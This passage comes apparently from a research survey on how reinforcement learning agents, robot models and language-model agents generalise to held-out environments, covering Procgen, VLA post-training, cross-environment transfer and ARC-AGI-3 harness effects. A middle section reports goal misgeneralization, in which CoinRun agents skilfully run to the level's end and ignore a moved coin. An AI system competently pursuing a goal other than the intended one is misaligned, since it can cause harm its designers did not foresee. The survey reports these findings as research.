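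The evidence is thinner in reinforcement learning. DARL, IPO and MLDG beat pooled training in their own papers, but those experiments date from 2017 to 2021 and involve small tasks and few domains. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an adversarial method significantly outperforms standard algorithms in Procgen, especially on hard levels, but new Procgen levels are not new domains in the strict sense. Zelezetsky and colleagues, whose noise method also improved results in Procgen, state that they do not try to learn an invariant encoder.

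Invariance cannot help when the same observation calls for different actions in different domains. Zhu and colleagues prove that a classifier without information about the domain then has an avoidable error of at least $\gamma\varepsilon/2$. Here $\varepsilon$ is how often the best answers for two domains conflict, and $\gamma$ is the smallest margin by which the best answer is more probable than the next. If the answers conflict 30% of the time and the margin is 0.6, the avoidable error is at least 9 percentage points.

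In one test, classifiers predicted the star ratings that unfamiliar reviewers gave to products. Older results for IRM and CORAL were slightly below those for pooled training. Giving the classifier 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings, raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%. The gain was much larger on a dataset where people disagreed about the sentiment of the same sentences. Pooled training, IRM and CORAL all scored between 48% and 50% on it, while a classifier that also received each person's demographic profile scored 90.5%. A delivery van that cannot see which road is blocked likewise needs information about the town it is in.

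## Tests on held-out levels, scenes and robot tasks

Researchers judge a generalisation method by how well its policies perform in environments kept out of training. These environments can be very similar to the training ones or quite different, and developers can gain information about them in ways that are easy to overlook. A low score can also be hard to interpret, since the agent may have lost its skill or may be using it to do the wrong thing.

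### Choosing what to hold out

Kirk and colleagues sort tests by where the test contexts lie relative to the training contexts. In one of their examples, a simulator has adjustable friction and gravity. During training, one of the two varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1.

| Kind of test | Friction | Gravity | What is new to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.5 | 1 | Nothing, since training covers this combination |
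| Combinatorial interpolation | 0.5 | 0.5 | The combination, though each value is familiar |
| Extrapolation in one setting | 0.2 | 0.5 | The friction value |
| Extrapolation in both settings | 1.1 | 1.5 | Both values |

A policy can pass the test in the top row and fail all the others. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect ordinary reinforcement learning to extrapolate correctly without prior knowledge or the ability to adapt during use. Extrapolation is hardest when the possible values have no natural order. Training with boxes of three different weights gives a robot some basis for lifting a box of a fourth weight, but training only on opening doors and drawers gives it little basis for turning a valve.

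Adding training contexts generally makes a test easier, even if the test values remain outside the training range. Training for more steps in the same contexts helps only up to a point, because it adds little variety.

Test contexts can influence which image augmentations and pretraining data researchers use, so it is not enough to exclude them only when choosing settings.

### Procgen

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style games. A random seed determines each level's layout and artwork, and where and when enemies appear. The agent receives a small colour image and chooses among 15 actions. In the standard test, it trains for 25 million steps on 200 levels and then plays levels from the full range the generator can produce. A harder version uses 500 training levels and 200 million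 steps.

Papers differ on whether training levels can reappear in the test. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) excludes them, while *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) samples from all levels. The generator can produce so many levels that any overlap should barely affect the scores.

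Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of the harder version to find out how many levels an agent needs to generalise. The agents strongly overfitted the small sets in almost every game, and closing the generalisation gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the set was large enough, adding levels also raised scores on the training levels, whereas a supervised learner normally fits a larger dataset less closely. The researchers suggest that a varied set contains easier levels that prepare the agent for harder ones. Larger networks learned faster and generalised better.

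In another experiment, the agents always played the same sequence of levels, moving to the next level after each success and starting again after a failure. They became competent at the first several levels in most games. When the researchers then put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Many older benchmarks, including the Atari games, train and test agents on a similar fixed sequence, so high scores on them are weak evidence of generalisation.

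Recent results show that new levels can still be difficult. The table lists selected results from *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026). A score of 0 corresponds to an agent trained without seeing the screen, and 1 is roughly the highest possible score.

| Game | Training steps | Training levels | New levels | New levels, always taking the likeliest action | New levels, random play |
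|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 25 million | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.44 | −0.01 |
| FruitBot | 25 million | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.72 | −0.03 |
| Heist | 25 million | 0.53 | −0.08 | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| Miner | 8 million | 0.52 | 0.39 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| CoinRun | 8 million | 0.15 | 0.14 | −0.29 | −0.34 |
| Dodgeball | 8 million | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.06 |

In the three games where the agent trained for the full 25 million steps, its average score was 0.60 on training levels and 0.33 on new ones. In Heist, the agent learned its training levels fairly well but did no better than random play on new ones. Its generalisation gap there grew from 0.24 after 8 million steps to 0.61 after 25 million, while its score on new levels hardly changed. In Dodgeball, the gap was tiny because the agent had learned almost nothing.

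The scores also depend on how the agent chooses actions from its policy, which gives each action a probability. The agent can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most likely action. In CoinRun, the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise, so the normalised scores can be converted into success rates. The agent reached the coin in about 57% of new levels when it sampled its actions, but in only about 36% when it took the most likely one. An agent acting at random reached it in about 33%. Two studies of the same network could therefore disagree about whether it had learned anything.

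### Finding out which change broke the policy

An agent may fail on a new Procgen level because the level has an unfamiliar background, more enemies, a longer jump, or all of these. The researcher can't test the agent on the same level with only the background changed, because they can choose only the seed, which changes everything together.

For this reason, Kirk and colleagues argue against relying entirely on generated levels. Such benchmarks measure generalisation in a broad sense, but researchers can vary only the number of training levels. They can't create the kinds of test in the friction and gravity table without modifying the generator. Kirk and colleagues recommend giving researchers direct control over the important factors and letting a generator set the rest.

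Several benchmarks do provide such control. The Distracting Control Suite takes simulated control tasks and changes the colours, the background or the camera angle by an adjustable amount. In 2021, Kirk and colleagues considered it the most complete benchmark of its kind, and no method at the time could solve the hardest combinations of these changes. RL-ViGen, from 2023, adapts a wider range of existing tasks, including robot manipulation. Zelezetsky and colleagues tested latent space perturbation on it in November 2026.

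CARL similarly lets researchers vary the physics of control tasks and games. They can set context variables such as gravity or the length of a pole, and decide whether the agent receives their values. None of CARL's environments includes every type of variation, so a full assessment requires several of them. ODRL offers similar control, but the methods tested on it receive data from the target environment. Scores are hard to compare across papers because some recent work on physical changes uses its own tests, such as the unfamiliar cars and stronger winds in the SPARC experiments.

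Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, derived bounds on the generalisation gap that appears when a test adds visual distractions. Under their smoothness assumptions, the most important factor is how far the encoder's features move when a distraction appears in an otherwise identical scene, and their experiments on simulated control tasks were consistent with this. Researchers who control the simulator can measure this distance by rendering the same scene with and without the distraction, but developers who don't know the target have no second image to compare.

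### Tuning on the test environments

Suppose a developer tries 20 settings, each with a true success rate of 50%, and runs 100 test episodes for each. The best setting will score about 59% by luck alone, so reporting that score would exaggerate the method's performance by about nine percentage points. The developer might also find a setting that really suits the test environments, but there would be no reason to expect the same advantage in an unknown target.

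Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared image classification algorithms on seven datasets, using three rules for choosing settings. They tested settings on images held back from the training domains, on each training domain left out in turn, or, under the "oracle" rule, on images from the test domain. No method clearly beat training on the pooled data, which suggests that much of the advantage reported for specialised methods came from weak baselines or uneven tuning.

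Reinforcement learning seems to have no equally broad study. The ODRL results and the game-by-game noise settings of latent space perturbation suggest that fair selection is difficult there too.

One solution is to hold back some training environments for choosing settings. With 200 Procgen levels, a developer could train an agent on 160 and compare settings on the other 40. This would show which settings work on new levels from the same generator, but not which work in a new domain. For that, the developer would need several training domains and would have to hold back at least one entirely.

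Researchers can also tailor an algorithm to a benchmark without training on its test levels, by keeping the ideas that raise its scores. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a Procgen competition that guarded against this. The organisers evaluated submissions on four additional games they had created, so an algorithm that worked only on the 16 public games would be at a disadvantage.

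### Outside images that resemble the test

Many visual methods use images from outside the training environment, such as ImageNet photographs, to pretrain the encoder or vary the training images. In *Normalization Enhances Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2024) argue that an ideal method for zero-shot generalisation should not need outside data or prior knowledge of the target.

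Many tests replace the background of a simulated robot with everyday scenes. If the encoder has already been trained on a large number of photographs, these scenes are less new to it than they are meant to be.

Li and colleagues propose a method that uses no outside images. During training, it replaces the average and spread of each feature in one image with those from another, which changes the image's apparent style. Another component learns to rescale the features and stays active during testing.

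On a simulated walking task with difficult video backgrounds, a standard algorithm scored 104 and the proposed method raised this to 166. Outside data gave two other methods a clear advantage. SVEA, which blends other images into the training images, scored 377, and a method with a pretrained image encoder scored 633.

The results were different in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the agents trained in one type of weather and were tested in six others. The table shows their average returns.

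| Method | Trained at a wet, cloudy sunset | Six new conditions | Trained in heavy rain at noon | Six new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 249 | 76 | 249 | 18 |
| With normalisation | 225 | 230 | 225 | 206 |
| SVEA with random filters | 221 | 153 | 243 | 81 |
| SVEA with outside photographs | 173 | 109 | 204 | 61 |

Normalisation preserved almost all of the training return, while blending in photographs of places worked less well than applying random filters. Li and colleagues conclude that SVEA's image changes did not resemble the changes in weather. The results support their objection, because the same kind of augmentation helped a lot with video backgrounds and much less with rain and low sun. However, they did not test the pretrained encoder in CARLA, so the comparison does not show whether pretraining has the same weakness.

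A developer with a real robot can download ImageNet, so using it is a reasonable way to prepare for an unknown target. But the test score may overestimate performance on targets that don't resemble ImageNet's images.

### Predicting generalisation from a network's weights

Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, tried to use the weights of a policy network to estimate how well the policy generalises, without running it in new environments. They trained many agents, measured each one's average reward in unfamiliar environments, and trained a second network to predict that reward. One version of the predictor receives the weights arranged like an image, and another receives statistics for each layer, such as the mean and variance.

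The study used CoinRun and Minigrid, in which an agent finds its way through a small grid with walls. Each Minigrid agent trained in one environment and was scored in 1,000 others. In CoinRun, 3,000 agents trained on 20 levels each and were scored on 500 new levels. The study then added the predicted score to the training objective of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, so that training favours weights associated with better generalisation. It reports that the resulting agents generalised better than those trained with ordinary PPO.

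The predictor evaluates a new agent from its weights alone, but it was trained using scores on unfamiliar levels. Once those scores influence training, the levels are no longer held out, and a fair test needs new ones. Even then, the result would apply only to levels from the same generator. A developer who doesn't know the target environment has no scores from it to train a predictor on.

Another limitation is that each CoinRun agent trained for only 150,000 steps, compared with 25 million in the standard Procgen test. A pattern that separates weak agents from slightly better ones may not hold for fully trained networks. Minigrid had so few possible layouts that the researchers added noise to the observations to make sure the test observations were new.

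### Competent agents with the wrong goal

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, normally at the far right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

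The agents trained on ten times as many levels as Cobbe and colleagues needed, in their hardest cases, to close the gap between training and test performance. More levels of this kind could not help, because "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every level, as "go to oranges" and "go to blue" did in the fruit example.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more random placement reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for agents to learn to find a coin anywhere in the level.

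The final score can hide this failure, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the entire difference.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall beside the coin's usual position. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases in which the agent reached it, it continued through to the right. The agent's policy and its critic, which estimates future reward during training, had learned different wrong goals from the same reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions next to the wall, and its estimates hardly changed when a coin was visible.

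Similar failures occurred in other games. Agents trained in mazes with cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Agents that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In a game that rewards opening chests, agents trained with few keys went out of their way to collect far more keys than they could use.

A low test score can therefore have two explanations. If an agent falls into pits on new levels, it has lost the skill it had in training, and more varied levels may help. If it runs past the coin, it is pursuing the wrong goal and needs training levels in which the coin and the right-hand end are in different places. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to record what the agent does as well as its reward. Langosco and colleagues point out that competently pursuing the wrong goal may be more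 dangerous, because a capable agent can cause harm that an incompetent one could not.

One proposed formal test compares how well a goal and a simple fixed rule each explain the agent's movements. It worked in a small grid world but is hard to compute for anything larger.

Data from the target environment can reveal the mistake even without rewards. In *CoinRun*, an agent called ACE continued learning, without rewards, in levels where the coin had been moved. It went back for coins in situations where the standard agent got stuck at the end of the level. This is a form of adaptation because ACE learned from the changed levels.

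### Robot models trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text, then teach it to imitate recorded demonstrations. Some now continue with reinforcement learning, which raises the question of whether training with rewards helps a robot in new situations.

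*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using OpenVLA, an open model, and a simulated arm that puts objects on a plate. Training included 16 objects, 16 table surfaces and varied positions. The researchers held out nine objects, five table surfaces and 16 other receptacles.

One version of the model learned from 16,000 demonstrations by a motion-planning program, and adding more did not improve performance. The other had a short warm-up on 140 demonstrations and was then trained with PPO, with small rewards for grasping and holding the right object and a larger one for placing it. This took about 42 hours on one graphics processor. The table shows success rates and the drop relative to each model's success rate under its training conditions.

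| Test | Imitation | Loss | Reinforcement learning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | | 93.8% | |
| New tables | 71.9% | 8% | 84.4% | 10% |
| Strong image disturbance | 50.5% | 35% | 66.7% | 29% |
| New objects | 45.3% | 42% | 71.4% | 24% |
| New receptacles | 61.5% | 21% | 75.0% | 20% |
| New wording of the instruction | 67.2% | 14% | 89.1% | 5% |
| New starting pose of the robot | 33.9% | 57% | 79.7% | 15% |
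| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6% | 63% | 74.5% | 21% |

The reinforcement learning version did better in every test, but it had also learned the original task better, so the relative drops in performance are more informative about generalisation. These were similar for both versions with new tables and receptacles, but much smaller for the reinforcement learning version when the robot started in a new pose or the object moved.

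Liu and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of situations the robot encountered through trial and error. It had learned to recover from failed grasps, which the motion planner's demonstrations probably didn't show. The advantage over imitation may therefore be smaller when the demonstrations come from humans and include mistakes and corrections. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they used only demonstrations from a motion planner, studied one type of task and did not use physical robots. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the improvement requires far more resources for training.

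The benefits also seem to depend on what the robot practises. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning in only one simulator. On benchmarks outside that training, its success rates changed by less than one percentage point, for example from 25.7% to 26.6% on tasks with moving objects. Changes this small mainly show that the extra training did no harm elsewhere, although the paper describes them as evidence that the gains transfer.

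Reinforcement learning had the least advantage under visual changes in Liu and colleagues' study, and later work has concentrated on these changes. In *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026), OpenVLA trained with PPO succeeded in an average of 77.9% of attempts with new table textures, lighting, target poses and clutter. Additional training objectives raised this to 87.0%.

Grooten (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, blended random ImageNet pictures into the robot's camera images. This raised success under unfamiliar conditions by 7.8 percentage points for one recent model and 10.0 for another. It worked only when the critic received the altered images and the policy received clean ones. When both received altered images, the policy collapsed within 100 rounds of training. Li and colleagues' objection also applies to this method, since it relies on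 outside photographs.

Extra practice may also change how varied a robot's behaviour is. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) found that attempts became more alike overall during reinforcement learning, although the successful ones became more varied. The paper argues that earlier researchers gave too little attention to how such changes affect generalisation.

Reinforcement learning does not necessarily correct what a model has wrongly learned from demonstrations. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) examines models that appear to treat an instruction as a cue for a memorised movement. The researchers took a model trained by imitation and trained it further with PPO on the original instructions and scenes. It then succeeded in more than 90% of attempts in the easiest conditions, but in only 16% to 55% when the test rearranged the scene or changed the task. These lower rates were within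 four percentage points of those before PPO. Changing the imitation data had a larger effect. In one group of tasks, success in rearranged scenes was 69% with the changed data and 22% with the original data, after the same reinforcement learning.

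## Tests of language-model agents in environments they were not trained on

Language-model agents, like robots, are often used in environments they were not trained on. A language model first learns to predict text, much of it from the internet. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning on a few interactive tasks, such as finding products on a simulated shopping site, but people use it for many others. Most of the environments an agent will work in never appear in its training, because simulators that can score its attempts are expensive to build and may be impossible to build for a company's private software.

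Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, studied which training environments best prepare an agent when developers don't know where people will use it. They focused on large changes, such as moving from shopping to solving mathematical problems, rather than moving from one shopping site to another.

### Training in one environment and testing in the others

The study used four text environments. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for a product that matches a request. In ALFWorld, it does household tasks by typing commands such as "open fridge". SciWorld has similar but longer tasks, set in a laboratory. Sokoban is a grid puzzle in which the agent pushes a box to a target, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in one environment for 150 steps and measured its success rate in the others.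 They ran each experiment with three seeds.

The agent attempts each task eight times, and the training algorithm, GRPO, compares the reward $R_j$ of each attempt with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}.$$

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if $A_j$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The reward is 10 for a success and 0 for a failure, so if two of the eight attempts succeed, $A_j$ is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns almost nothing.

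Llama almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld at first, so Liu and colleagues had to prepare it. They trained one version in WebShop for 20 steps, and another to imitate expert demonstrations in SciWorld and its own recorded attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives the second version's success rates before and after reinforcement learning.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
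|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Success rose sharply in the training environment and fell in all twelve other cases. An environment that "generalises well" in this study is therefore one where training makes the agent lose less of what it could already do. For example, Liu and colleagues point out that training in Sokoban gave better results in SciWorld (13.0%) than training in ALFWorld did (10.0%), although ALFWorld looks far more like SciWorld. Both scores were below the starting model's 18.0%.

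### Which training environments did least harm

Two properties of the training environment were associated with smaller losses. The first is the richness of its state information, which Liu and colleagues measured as the average number of characters in an observation. The second is planning complexity, measured as the average number of steps the starting model took, counting each failure as 50 steps. The last column below averages the losses in the previous table.

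| Training environment | Characters per observation | Average steps | Average loss elsewhere, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 6.7 |

SciWorld and Sokoban have long observations and require long plans. WebShop has long product descriptions, but the agent mostly checks one product after another. ALFWorld has about half as much text. Realism did not help, since Sokoban is the most abstract of the four and ALFWorld simulates a home.

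With only four environments, many other properties could produce the same ordering, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative. The planning measure is also weak. ALFWorld, which did the most harm, and SciWorld, which did the least, differ by only 1.5 steps. Because each failure counts as 50 steps, the measure mostly reflects how often the starting model failed, and it ranks the environments in the same order as their failure rates.

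Another possible explanation is that agents forget more when they learn more. Training raised success by 60.6 points in ALFWorld but by only 20.2 in SciWorld. To check this, the researchers trained agents for longer in Sokoban and SciWorld, the two environments where training had caused the smallest losses elsewhere. After 300 steps, the Sokoban agent had gained 68.4 points in Sokoban, and its average loss in other environments had grown from 3.7 to 4.7 points. After 240 steps, the SciWorld agent had gained 41.8 points in SciWorld, and its average loss elsewhere was 4.0. The agents did forget more as they learned more, but both still lost less than the one trained in ALFWorld.

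### Irrelevant text, thinking and warm-up

If long observations help, developers could lengthen them artificially. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to the observations in half of the training attempts and left the tasks and rewards unchanged. This is domain randomisation applied to text. They recommend adding more irrelevant text until success in the training environment starts to fall. Choosing the amount this way requires no data from the target environment.

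Across both versions of the model, the added text improved 11 of the 15 results in other environments, lowered three and left one unchanged. The largest improvement was for the first version after training in Sokoban, whose success rate in WebShop rose from 15.0% to 24.8%. But that version had scored 34.4% in WebShop before it trained in Sokoban. In only one of the 15 cases did an agent trained with the added text do better than its starting model. (That was the second version trained in WebShop, which scored 25.8% in ALFWorld, up from 21.9%.)

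Liu and colleagues regard this experiment as causal evidence that richness matters. It is good evidence that adding irrelevant text helps, but the text in Sokoban is long because it lists the positions of walls and boxes, which the agent needs. Learning to ignore an irrelevant remark about a wall is a different skill from reading a long list of coordinates. One of their suggested additions also needs care, because it puts a monitor displaying a random WebShop page in an ALFWorld room, which would show the agent text from one of the test environments.

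Letting the agent reason in writing before each action needs no target data either. Without this step, results in other environments were worse in 13 of 17 comparisons. The worst case was the second version trained in ALFWorld, which scored 1.0% in WebShop without written reasoning and 30.5% with it. The researchers turned reasoning off in testing as well as in training, so part of the drop may be due to WebShop being hard without reasoning. Success in the training environment would have been a poor guide to whether to include reasoning. When trained in Sokoban, the second version scored 74.8% there without reasoning and 49.8% with it, but it did worse without reasoning in all three other environments.

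The imitation warm-up is different because it protected only the environments it included. The table of results for the first version is less discouraging in Sokoban, which the warm-up left out:

| Reinforcement learning in | Tested in | Without imitation warm-up | With imitation warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop (included) | 34.4% → 15.0% | 38.3% → 34.0% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld (included) | 25.8% → 10.8% | 21.9% → 17.0% |
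| WebShop | Sokoban (left out) | 12.5% → 12.8% | 14.1% → 9.0% |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban (left out) | 12.5% → 14.0% | 14.1% → 9.8% |

The recordings from ALFWorld and WebShop were the model's own attempts, including failed ones, so even poor data from an environment helped preserve performance there. Because recordings from a test environment are target data, the benefit in the first two rows is a result about domain adaptation. The last two rows show what happened in an environment the developers had not covered. Liu and colleagues advise making the warm-up as broad as possible when the target is unknown.

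### Gym-V: transfer between visual puzzles and games

In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study with images. They built 179 computer-generated environments and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that accepts images. For each of six puzzle categories, they trained the model on all but two of that category's environments, then tested it on the two held-out environments from every category. The table shows how much training changed the model's scores, which are on a scale of 0 to 100.

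| Trained on | Algorithmic | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 |

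Of the 30 results in a different category, 25 are gains. Meng and colleagues conclude that categories with varied skills transfer broadly and that narrow ones can do harm. When they summed the gains for each category, the total was highest for Cognition (33.1), which includes mental rotation and pattern completion, and lowest for Geometry (17.1).

The evidence about Geometry is fairly convincing, since training on it caused three of the five losses. The result for Cognition is less convincing, because its total includes the 16.7 points gained on new Cognition puzzles. Without each category's gain on its own puzzles, Algorithmic has the highest total (27.8) and Cognition drops to fifth (16.4). But that comparison slightly understates the benefit of training on Cognition, because it excludes Cognition puzzles, where scores rose substantially whatever the model trained on. Some of these gains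 may come from learning something general, such as how to give answers in the expected form.

The researchers also trained the model on each of four games separately and tested it on all four. Training on FrozenLake, where the player crosses a frozen grid without falling into a hole, raised the model's score in that game from 0.3 to 97.7. It also raised the score by 6.5 points in Minesweeper and 8.6 in Sokoban, but lowered it from 0.2 to −2.5 in 2048, where the player slides numbered tiles together to merge them. Training on any of the other three games raised the scores in all four, by 0.9 to 45.0 points.

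Meng and colleagues suggest that training can give a model a default strategy that works in the source and is wrong in the target. FrozenLake rewards cautious local moves, while every move in 2048 rearranges the whole board and adds a tile at random. Similarly, a model can often solve a geometry puzzle by reading a quantity off the picture, but an algorithmic puzzle requires it to simulate a procedure step by step. The two-road van has the same problem when it always takes the short road. The explanation is plausible, but scores alone can't confirm it. Recordings of play would be better evidence, as they were for the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. The loss of 2.7 points is nearly half the 6.0 points gained by training on 2048 itself.

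Training mostly raised scores in environments the model was not trained on in Gym-V, but mostly lowered them in the study by Liu and colleagues. One likely reason is that Gym-V's model started with scores between 0.2 and 5.5 in the four games, so its scores could not fall much. Liu and colleagues prepared a model that already had some ability in each environment so that they could measure what it would forget.

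Meng and colleagues also found that how they presented a task mattered more than the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. In Sokoban, for example, the model barely improved when it saw only the current image, but it learned effectively when it also saw its last few moves. Memory has an even larger effect in the best-known test of language models in unfamiliar games.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by experimenting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs relative to a human baseline, which is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level. A score of 100% means completing every level with no more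 actions than the baseline. The scoring meets the single-episode standard for zero-shot transfer because exploratory moves count against the player.

The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51% when the test appeared in March 2026 to 7.78% in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model had scored 99.9% by September and, in a closely related run, had used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

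These results depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and sends back its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The adapted harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when the conversation grows too long. The table combines ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6 Astra with later ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

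| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. The figure is probably the adapted score, since the page's figures for the other three models match their adapted scores.

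OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much on this benchmark. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh on each move. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and summarise long conversations, and its products do the same. Turning on both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

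The standard harness therefore gives such a model both a new game and a new way to remember. A developer who plans to use GPT-6.2 Astra in an unfamiliar environment would normally leave its memory on, so the adapted score is more relevant to that use. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, and it shows how much a model's performance can drop when its interface changes. ARC Prize argues that a truly general system should succeed under either condition. Neither harness gives the model any information about the hidden games.

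A harness can also use information from the test. Zeng and colleagues built one in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens in the game, and plans with it. With no change to the models' weights, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games, and a combination of two Claude models reached about 99%. However, the researchers reran every game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the better score. This is selection on the test domain, which is impossible when the target is unknown.

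### Why the scores can't be credited to a training method

GPT-6.2 Astra's result is strong evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar games quickly, but much weaker evidence about how to train such a model. Liu and colleagues could attribute changes to training in Sokoban because they tested the same model before and after it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish their training data or the full list of environments they use to train their models. The improvement from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 might come from broader pretraining, reinforcement learning in more games, training on puzzles made to resemble ARC's, or better note-taking. Outsiders can't separate the effects of these changes because they have no version of the model that lacks just one of them.

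*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open-source language model that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent tests guesses about a game's rules with short series of actions and saves confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. It never updates its weights on the test games, though one submission used weights trained by reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the performance to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

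### What "unseen" means after broad pretraining

Researchers can list the 200 Procgen levels on which an agent trained, so they know that any other level is new to it. Nobody can make such a list for a language model trained on much of the internet. Sokoban, Minesweeper and 2048 have many guides and solutions online, and WebShop and ALFWorld were public well before Llama 3.1 appeared. Liu and colleagues call an environment unseen if the agent did not train in it during the reinforcement learning under study. The model's earlier training data may still have described the environment, and in most of their tests the warm-up had also included it.

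For the earlier ARC puzzles, the organisers report record scores only on hidden sets, which reduces the risk of overfitting and contamination (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table above also come from games that are not public, so a model can't have memorised their solutions unless the games leaked.

But the hidden games may still resemble games an agent has trained on. Anyone can play the 25 public demonstration games, and a company could generate thousands of similar ones for training. The hidden games would then be more like new Procgen levels than a new domain in the strict sense. Outsiders cannot easily judge how similar the hidden games are to the public ones, although ARC Prize reports that one competitor found that scores on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results.

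Using an environment newer than the model has a similar weakness. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's knowledge cut-off. The training data can't have included anything about the finished game, but it could have included a great deal about the original *Slay the Spire*.

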